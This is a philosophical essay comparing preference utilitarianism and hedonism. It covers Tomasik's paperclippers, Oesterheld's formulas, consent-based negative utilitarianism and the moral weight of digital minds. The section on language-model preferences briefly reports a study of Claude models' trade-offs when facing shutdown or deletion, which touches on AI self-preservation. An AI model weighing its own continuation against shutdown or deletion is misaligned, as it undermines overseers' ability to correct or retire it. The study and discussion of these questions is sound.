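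Tomasik also quotes a dissenting view from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who describes mathematically optimal problem solvers that need no explicit concept of consciousness. Tomasik thinks it is up to us whether to call these systems unconscious or decide that our idea of consciousness is too narrow. That makes his argument less useful against the friend, who could choose the narrower definition. Even if intelligence brings consciousness with it, a conscious agent might still feel no pleasure or pain.

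Some hedonists might want to build minds that seek good things because they enjoy them but avoid harm without suffering. Such a mind would move its hand off a hot stove as a robot does. To a hedonist, this seems to have only benefits. Tomasik calls the idea overly parochial because he thinks any violated preference is bad to some degree. But he might care slightly more about ordinary suffering, so he allows that these minds could be better than the default.

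In a related proposal, David Pearce suggests giving people robotic devices, with a manual override, that would stop them from touching the stove. Tomasik finds these less troubling because they would prevent the harm rather than just make it painless. But he doubts they could handle many different dangers without a higher intelligence of their own.

### A world of paperclippers

In his later essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines that only 0.01% of the conscious creatures on Earth can feel happiness or suffering, and that these creatures mainly want to avoid extreme suffering. The other 99.99% are conscious but feel neither. They have an extremely strong desire for more paperclips, and when something thwarts it they don't feel bad but look for another way. You have a switch that reduces extreme suffering if you pull it down and creates paperclips if you push it up. (Tomasik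 stipulates that only the next few years matter, so that you can't do much to change how many creatures of each kind exist.)

A hedonist pulls the switch down. A preference utilitarian has to push it up if the desires are equally strong and the switch does as much for each creature, because the paperclippers outnumber the others 9,999 to 1. Tomasik tells the paperclippers he is sorry, "but not that sorry," and pulls it down.

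Tomasik doesn't put a number on the weight he gives paperclippers. He gives them some weight, because he would make paperclips for them if doing so had no downside, but less than he gives a human with an equally intense desire to escape agony. If the switch helps every creature equally and the weights add up, the choice implies that each paperclipper counts for less than 1/9,999 of a sufferer, or about 0.01%. He might instead hold that no number of thwarted paperclippers could outweigh extreme suffering, in which case there is no fixed ratio.

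Tomasik weighs desires by how much he resonates with them, but someone who doesn't resonate with mice could ignore the shivering mouse on the same grounds. His definition of suffering as the motivation to end one's current mental state suggests a more principled answer. The paperclippers want to change the world outside them, so he could say that desires about one's own experience matter more than desires about anything else. That would be a large step back towards hedonism, but it wouldn't depend on whose desires he resonates with.

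### Reading preferences off a physical system

Caspar Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to work out mathematically which things have preferences. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change at each step according to fixed rules. Nobody labels any of the patterns in it as agents. For any pattern, or structure, Oesterheld asks how likely it is that its goal is to maximize a given utility function u, which assigns a score to every possible history of the world. He answers with Bayes' theorem:

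P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

Here str@i means that the structure exists at time step i. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have picked this structure. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal u before you look at the structure, which is higher for simpler goals. P(str@i) is the overall probability of the structure.

To use invented numbers, suppose a thermostat has only two candidate goals, keeping the room at 22.5 degrees, with a prior probability of 1%, and not caring about anything, with 99%. Suppose also that a chooser with the temperature goal picks a thermostat one time in ten, and an indifferent chooser picks one one time in 100,000. The probability that the thermostat has the temperature goal is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0000099), or about 99%.

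To get a structure's welfare, Oesterheld multiplies the score that each utility function gives the actual history by that function's probability, and adds up the results:

U = Σ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

The sum runs over all utility functions u, and h is the actual history. Tomasik then adds up the welfare of all structures at all times. A rock would presumably count as not caring about anything, so it would have no effect on which history is best. This gives him a precise way to distinguish an unfeeling agent from a rock, but it doesn't give him a reason to care about the difference.

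The formula doesn't discount the thermostat for being simple, and because it favours simple goals, it probably gives the thermostat more weight. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He can't check this, because nobody can compute the formula even in principle. The formula also leaves open how to compare different agents' preferences, since doubling all of one agent's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count twice as much in the sum.

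Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* later produced a hedonic version by changing one term. It replaces u(h), how well the world actually satisfies the agent's preferences, with E[u(h) | a], how well you would expect the world to satisfy them given only the agent's physical state, a. For example, if Anna cares most about preserving the environment, and her memories of books, statistics and trips to the Arctic imply that it is in bad shape, the formula counts her as unhappy regardless of the environment's actual condition.

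This version, much like Heathwood's 2006 theory, treats happiness as believing that you have what you want. But the formula doesn't require the agent to feel anything, so a non-conscious alien with false records of trillions of digits of pi would count as happy. Oesterheld also acknowledges the problem that a brain can contain information its owner can't access or uses badly. For example, someone may feel much safer on the road than the statistics in his memory justify, and the formula would then underestimate his happiness.

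### Vulcans and zombies

Philosophers still disagree about whether a being needs feelings to matter morally. David Chalmers holds that consciousness of any kind is both necessary and sufficient. His test cases are zombies, which function just like us but have no experiences, and Vulcans, named after the Star Trek species, which are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. Tomasik's paperclippers are probably Vulcans. Chalmers would let a runaway trolley kill five zombies to save one conscious human, but he thinks it would be "monstrous" to kill a Vulcan to shorten a trip to work by an hour.

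In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have moral status. He replies to Chalmers that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for the sake of your commute, although a rainforest has no welfare. He thinks Chalmers can't explain why consciousness alone makes a Vulcan's life go better or worse for the Vulcan. Consciousness might be valuable as beauty is, without being good for whoever has it. Smithies concludes that we can't deny moral status to zombies without denying it to Vulcans too.

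The rainforest reply is only partly convincing, because killing the Vulcan seems to wrong the Vulcan, not just to destroy something precious. But this intuition may not support Chalmers either. We tend to imagine a Vulcan who has plans and wants to go on living, and a preference utilitarian can object to the killing for that reason. A better test would be a Vulcan who sees colours and hears sounds but wants nothing. On Chalmers's view, this being still has moral status, but a preference utilitarian has no preferences to count. It is much less obvious that killing this Vulcan would be monstrous.

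*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) agrees with Smithies that welfare requires feelings, on the grounds that something can't be good for you if you feel nothing at all about it. But Mogensen denies that only welfare matters. He describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects rationally, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is valuable and acts on them, but nothing in his description requires her to have emotions. Mogensen argues that such an agent's autonomy deserves respect even if nothing can be good or bad for that agent. He leaves open whether autonomy itself requires consciousness.

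If the paperclippers are autonomous, we might therefore wrong them by taking control of their lives. We wouldn't necessarily have to make paperclips for them, since respecting someone's choices is different from carrying them out. It's also unclear whether they are autonomous in Mogensen's sense, because someone who thinks paperclips are worth any sacrifice may not be judging value accurately.

Others don't think moral standing requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several of them, including Ladak, who concluded in 2024 that an AI system that isn't conscious may still have it, provided its preferences and goals are complex enough.

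### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have stable preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and had them start the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. With lengths held equal across tasks, they usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors.

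In another experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Nearly all the models preferred questions that would lead to the sort of text they write when they can write anything, which is mostly contemplative. They preferred these to every category of real question from Quora, and they avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations.

More capable models were also more consistent, in that they less often chose A over B, B over C and then C over A. The correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67. Some models tended to pick the first option, and others the second, whatever the options were. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60. For choices between occupational tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

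Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three of Anthropic's Claude models explore a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters on topics the model had earlier said it liked. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. When exploring freely, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters per session in its favourite room and about two in each of the others. When the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the critical room only 2, it still read more letters in its favourite room, by 6.0 to 4.0. When the critical room paid 20 coins and the favourite only 2, the favourite room's lead almost disappeared, at 3.6 to 3.3.

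The other two models were easier to sway. Claude Sonnet 4 did 55% of its reading in its favourite room when it could explore freely, but once the critical room paid more, it read 4.6 letters there and 2.5 in its favourite. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite to begin with and also pursued the coins. This is hard to interpret because nobody had told the models what the coins were for. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also reports many weak, unstable or absent trade-offs when Claude models faced consequences such as shutdown or deletion.

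A hedonist can't learn from these results whether the models feel anything. Wang and colleagues take no position on that. Tagliabue and Dung ask how to measure a model's welfare, assuming it has any, and they remain unsure whether their methods succeed. Greater consistency wouldn't settle the matter, since a working thermostat is perfectly consistent. The results matter more to a preference utilitarian who thinks being disposed to choose something is enough for wanting it. Someone who requires genuine attraction, as Heathwood does in his 2019 paper, would still have to find out whether the models are attracted to the tasks they choose or merely disposed to choose them, like the man who turns on every radio he sees.

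## Creating new beings and weighing their preferences

Tomasik separates two readings of preference utilitarianism with an example he credits Lukas Gloor with inspiring. Suppose you could give everyone an extra preference that 2 + 2 equal 4, which nothing could frustrate. If what matters is that beings have satisfied preferences, this would benefit billions of people, and making them also want 2 + 3 to equal 5 would benefit them more.

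On the satisfaction reading, which Tomasik follows in most of his essay, satisfying a preference has value whatever the preference is for, so the wish about arithmetic makes the world better. On the object reading, value lies in the things beings already want. People want health and company, and a new wish about arithmetic doesn't help them get either.

The labels come from a dialogue by Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), *Value Based on Preferences*. Österberg defends the satisfaction reading and links it to a benevolent spectator, who wishes everyone well without sharing their wants. Rabinowicz defends the object reading and links it to a participant, who takes on each person's position and wants. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) also prefers the object reading, because it fits what wanting is like. If Ronnie wants to dance,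 what appeals to him is dancing, not the more complicated situation of dancing while wanting to. Both readings can give the same answer about how well off Ronnie is, but their answers differ when you can change what he wants.

The object reading also has the odd implication that if we want the rainforests to survive even in a world where nobody cares about them, their survival would be valuable in that world, although it would satisfy no one. Rabinowicz accepts this. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that the view isn't utilitarian, because it no longer concerns how well anyone's life goes. Van Roojen (1996) shares the worry and suggests judging each possible world by the preferences of the people in it.

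### Beings who don't exist yet

Tomasik takes a similar approach to beings we might create. What we should do depends on who will exist, which itself depends on what we do. He guesses that we should judge each option by the wishes of everyone who would exist if we chose it. If one option creates a being who wishes it hadn't been created, and another creates a being who is indifferent, the second is better, all else being equal, because nobody would then have a complaint.

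That seems right, but Tomasik leaves out a harder case, the option of creating a being who is delighted to exist. Under the same procedure, this option gains a supporter and beats the other two. You could then improve any outcome by filling it with beings designed to approve of it, which is the arithmetic trick again. To rule this out, you have to count the unhappy being's complaint but not the delighted being's approval.

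Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism is the view that frustrated preferences are bad but creating new satisfied ones does no good. Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, explains the view with Singer's image of a moral ledger, in which creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. A life with 1,000 equally strong preferences, all satisfied, comes to −1,000 + 1,000 = 0, the same as never having lived. If one preference stays frustrated, the life comes to −1.

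Many people will find it hard to believe that a single disappointment makes a wonderful life worse than none. Tomasik thinks that creating a frustrated preference is clearly bad and is unsure whether creating a satisfied one is good. The object reading doesn't by itself justify this asymmetry. If only the wants of existing beings count, a new frustrated preference should be as irrelevant as a new satisfied one, so the asymmetry is an extra assumption. Dietz adds that antifrustrationism departs from the spirit of giving people what they want, because it treats frustration as bad in itself, whether or not anyone cares about avoiding it.

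An ordinary hedonist avoids this problem. On this view, pleasure is good wherever it occurs, so creating a happy being is good in the same way as cheering up an existing one. The hedonist can also explain a case that Dietz cites in favour of the satisfaction reading. You seem to benefit a friend by introducing her to a hobby she will come to love, even though you create the desire that the hobby satisfies. The obvious reason this benefits her, while the wish about arithmetic wouldn't, is that she enjoys the hobby. If people took intense delight in 2 + 2 equalling 4, giving them a preference for it would seem much less silly.

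### No common scale

When preferences conflict, as Chris's and Dorothy's do, a preference utilitarian has to compare their strengths. Economists can measure the relative strength of one person's preferences by looking at that person's choices between gambles. If Ann doesn't mind whether she gets tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water, tea lies halfway between water and coffee for her. You can score water, tea and coffee 0, 50 and 100, or 0, 5 and 10, and predict the same choices. Her choices don't determine whether she wants coffee more than Bob does. Tomasik quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who compares changing the scale to switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which doesn't make a room any warmer.

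One solution is to weight preferences by power. Economists can ask what people would pay, but then a billionaire's wish to spend a little more on his yacht may count for more than a homeless girl's wish for a winter coat. We could also give everyone the share they could win by bargaining. This avoids having to look inside minds, but it gives no weight to animals, babies or the unborn unless someone powerful cares about them.

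Tomasik's intuition is that everyone should count equally, but he admits that this can look like rigging the vote. In a dispute over preserving wilderness, for example, he and a conservationist might compromise between their views. If he then counts the wild animals that other animals eat alive, their preferences far outweigh the conservationist's, and the conservationist may complain that Tomasik has added voters who favor his side. Imagining that you might turn out to be any of these beings doesn't settle the dispute, because you would first have to decide how likely you were to be each of them. Giving them all the same chance already assumes that they should count equally.

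It's also unclear what it means to give preferences equal weight. You could score every being's worst possible outcome 0 and its best 100. An agent whose only possible outcomes are getting 62 cookies or 63 would then gain 100 points from the 63rd cookie. For someone else, 100 points is the difference between days of torture followed by death and a fulfilling life. Tomasik can't accept that these are comparable, so he would weight preferences by the intensity of the feelings involved and leave the normalized scores to game theory.

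This gives the right answer about the cookies, but it borrows the hedonist's measure of strength and offers no obvious way to weigh an alien that pursues goals without feeling anything. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly object that methods giving every agent an equal say ignore the emotional side of desire and may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. They also think that bargaining weights come perilously close to "might makes right".

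### Preferences that last

The same problem arises within a single life, since people change their minds. Someone who resolved last month to exercise three times a week may no longer care. Tomasik says preference utilitarians usually ignore this problem because the present self has all the power.

Tomasik suggests treating each person-moment, meaning one being at one moment, as having its own preferences. He thinks the preference of a being that holds the same idealized preference for a billion years should count for far more than that of a being that appears for a millisecond, has a similar preference satisfied, and vanishes. If each person-moment lasts a millisecond, the long-lived being's preference counts about 30 billion billion times as much.

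He concedes that this could be counterintuitive. Helping the old might matter more than helping the young, if the old have wanted a happy old age for longer than the young have wanted anything. One could reply that the young will later have preferences about their youth, and that we should satisfy these in advance. Passive preferences, which you have without thinking about them, make the counting harder, because you always prefer not to be beaten up but prefer it much more strongly during a beating.

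### From a refusal to a theory of consent

Someone might say she wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken at face value, her statement implies that torture is infinitely bad for her. If we add her preferences to everyone else's, no finite benefit to other people could justify torturing her for a second.

Tomasik doesn't want one person to dominate the calculation like this. She may be wrong about how bad the torture would be, and she is probably discounting the later pleasure unfairly. Her neurons presumably don't react infinitely more strongly to torture than to happiness. But he doesn't want to overrule her because of how her neurons react, so he would treat her preference as finite but extremely strong. He adds that few people have the reverse preference, accepting endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss, so people like her push the total in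 a negative direction.

Most people would accept the second of torture. Tomasik points out that if it were bad enough, they might change their minds while it lasted and refuse any reward for letting it continue. We then have to choose between the person-moments who made the deal and the ones enduring the torture.

In his later essay about Alice and Bob, on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik sides with those who are suffering. He arrives at consent-based negative utilitarianism, which holds that happiness cannot outweigh suffering so bad that the sufferer, at that moment, rejects the trade or wishes not to exist. A pinprick is not that bad if the person feeling it is still glad to be alive.

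In one of Tomasik's two examples, you can create 100 people, of whom 99 would be glad to exist and one would wish not to have existed. He thinks you shouldn't create them. In the other, someone agrees to ten minutes of excruciating pain for a later reward. He stands by his decision for nine and a half minutes, but during the worst half-minute, agony and terror overwhelm him and he wishes he had never agreed. Tomasik considers the deal bad, even though the person accepts it for 19 times as long as he rejects it. So Tomasik is no longer just counting person-moments, but giving precedence to those in unbearable agony.

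If you don't create the 100 people, the 99 never exist to be disappointed. But the man in the second example already exists and wants his reward, so forbidding the deal frustrates him. An antifrustrationist could easily reject the first bargain and still hesitate over the second.

Tomasik represents each moment as an arrow that points up if the person endorses existing and down if they reject it. The arrow's length shows how strongly they feel. On the strict version of his theory, any downward arrow makes a life bad on balance. On the weak version, downward arrows count for much more than upward ones, but enough upward arrows can still outweigh them.

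To use invented numbers, suppose the upward arrows of each of the 99 people add up to 10, and the hundredth person's downward arrows also add up to 10. The strict version rules out creating them. If the weak version gives downward arrows 50 times the weight of upward ones, the score is 990 − 500 = 490, and creating them is acceptable. If the hundredth person endures torture and has downward arrows that add up to 100, the score is 990 − 5,000 = −4,010, and creating them is wrong. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, though Tomasik would reply that counting both directions equally is just as arbitrary, since no neutral scale exists.

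Tomasik's intuition favours a weaker view than the strict version. He doesn't think that a few brief suicidal feelings during an emotional upheaval make an otherwise nice life bad. He is much less willing to let the rest of a life outweigh torture, and imagines the tormented person-moments asking the happy ones, "How dare you?" He admits that the happy ones could ask the same of anyone who would have prevented their existence.

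### Worse for everyone?

Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, argues that negative utilitarian theories can require us to make everyone worse off. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their well-being. The trade would leave each person 5 units better off. But if a theory counts suffering three times as much as happiness, it values the trade at 10 − 15 = −5 and requires us to prevent it.

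This is a serious problem for a theory that multiplies suffering by a fixed number. Tomasik can avoid it because he allows the trade if people still endorse it while they are suffering. If they don't, he denies that the trade is better for everyone, since it is worse for the person-moments who object. He also borrows a caution from Magnus Vinding, another writer on suffering: many apparent trades of suffering for happiness really prevent other suffering. For example, people may go to the gym to avoid stress or illness.

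Ord counts persons where Tomasik counts person-moments, and the choice between them matters a great deal. A woman might wish at the worst point of labour that she had never become pregnant, and an hour later be very glad she did. Leaving the child's interests aside, most of us would say that things turned out well for her. On the strict version of Tomasik's theory, her wish during labour is enough to rule out the pregnancy, despite her later gladness. That seems hard to justify unless we treat her at that moment as almost a different person.

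Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author, makes a darker version of Ord's objection. He says that killing concentration-camp prisoners to spare them suffering, when they wanted to live and would eventually have escaped, would make you their enemy, because you would be attending to only some of their concerns. Tomasik asks instead whether it would have been better to prevent their existence. He agrees with Shulman about prisoners who remained glad to exist throughout. If a prisoner at some moment rejected having been born, he replies, the prisoner's wishes conflict, so any choice opposes some of them. This answers the charge of enmity but doesn't explain why the wish not to exist should take priority.

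### Small steps from a pinprick to agony

Ord also argues against any threshold of suffering above which no amount of happiness can outweigh it. His argument uses a sequence of pains from a pinprick to extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the one before. If each is only finitely worse than the last, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. With 1,000 steps, each making the pain 10% worse, agony would be 1.1^1,000, or roughly 10^41, times as bad. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so enough additional happiness should outweigh the agony. To reject this conclusion, a defender of thresholds has to say that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse, that adding one more pinprick does, or that extra happiness eventually stops adding value.

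Tomasik answers that his threshold isn't odd, because it falls where the sufferer stops endorsing existence. This explains where the threshold is but not why crossing it should matter infinitely, since a tiny increase in pain can take someone from barely endorsing life to barely rejecting it. The weak version handles such small changes better. If downward arrows count 50 times as much, going from an arrow of +0.01 to one of −0.01 changes the score only from 0.01 to −0.5. But then enough happy people could justify any suffering, including the torture of one person.

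Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* raises this point against Ord's side. Classical utilitarianism implies that we should create vast amounts of extreme suffering if it makes enough happy individuals even happier. So both sides have to accept something ugly, and Ord's argument shows only what we must accept to avoid this particular conclusion.

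### Pleasures nobody has felt

Shulman also questions the intuition behind the theory, that nothing could compensate for torture. Perhaps we think this only because we have never felt anything good enough. Natural selection would have favored making our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a moment but gains much less from one sexual encounter. Artificial minds needn't share this imbalance.

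Tomasik grants most of this in the other essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering. He thinks pleasures as intense as torture are probably possible, and feeling one might well change his mind. But he compares the experience to a pill that would make Gandhi want to commit murder, which Gandhi would refuse to take. Being extremely happy involves being extremely motivated to stay that way, so the experience would change his motives as well as inform him. He would refuse a million years of such happiness in exchange for an hour of equally extreme suffering.

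Tomasik also replies that beings we never create have no frustrated preferences, though he recognizes that this already assumes a view like antifrustrationism. Because there is no scale for comparing a blissful being's gratitude with a tortured animal's wish for relief, he chooses to focus on the animal.

These replies explain why Tomasik needn't change his values, but Shulman's point still weakens the argument from consent. In 2013 Tomasik relied on the fact that few people would accept endless discomfort for a second of bliss, but minds that would accept it might be common among artificial ones. Tomasik himself imagines thinking, in a moment of extreme happiness, that it was worth infinite suffering. If a person in a moment of agony gets a veto because they would accept no compensation, a person in a moment of bliss who would accept any amount of suffering for it seems to deserve one too.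 Tomasik can refuse this second veto only because he cares more about suffering, which the argument from consent was supposed to help justify.

### Large populations of digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could get far more well-being from the same resources than humans can. We could copy them quickly, run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, and design them to feel intense pleasure without boredom. A hedonist who thinks creating happy beings is good should want a future full of these minds. If they already existed, a simple utilitarian calculation would imply that we should give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

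On the satisfaction reading, such minds would be even easier to please. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. These wishes are like the earlier one about arithmetic, but the minds that hold them could exist on a scale that competes with us for resources. The minds may not even need to be conscious, if having a preference is just a matter of how a system behaves. *Trivially Satisfied Desires* (Hemmerich, 2023) treats desires like these as a general problem for theories that equate well-being with getting what you want. You could exclude preferences that seem unreasonable, but designers could instead give the minds ordinary wishes for friendship and achievement and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

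Antifrustrationists see no gain in creating any of these minds, and a loss if some of their preferences would go unsatisfied. But once the minds exist, their unsatisfied preferences count as losses, just as anyone else's do, and a large enough population could still have a stronger claim than we do to most of what we own.

Under consent-based negative utilitarianism, creating digital minds is acceptable if they endorse their existence at every moment. The strict version would rule out almost any project that creates a large population, because a single mind wishing it had never existed would make it unacceptable. If one mind in a billion ever came to wish this, a population of 100 billion would contain about 100 such minds. The weak version might allow the project, depending on how intensely those minds rejected their existence.

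Designers could also try to engineer new minds' preferences so that the minds consent to the arrangements we make for them. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with doing this, a question that is particularly awkward for a theory based on consent. Tomasik considers creatures who live in unending agony and still prefer to have existed. A hedonistic negative utilitarian would count only the agony, but Tomasik finds it hard to say whether such lives are acceptable. He suggests that the part of the brain producing the agony may be a sub-agent that doesn't consent, but he worries that every brain probably contains some part that is upset at any given time.

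Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. By a total utilitarian's standards, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Because the future could be so rich, ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also want the compromise to limit the creation of extremely bad lives, even at some cost to humans. Tomasik would care most about that limit. He expects a decent portion of future suffering to come from agents who endure severe torment for most or all of their lives, and who presumably reject their existence while the torment lasts. He would therefore condemn much the same thing on both his hedonistic and consent-based views.
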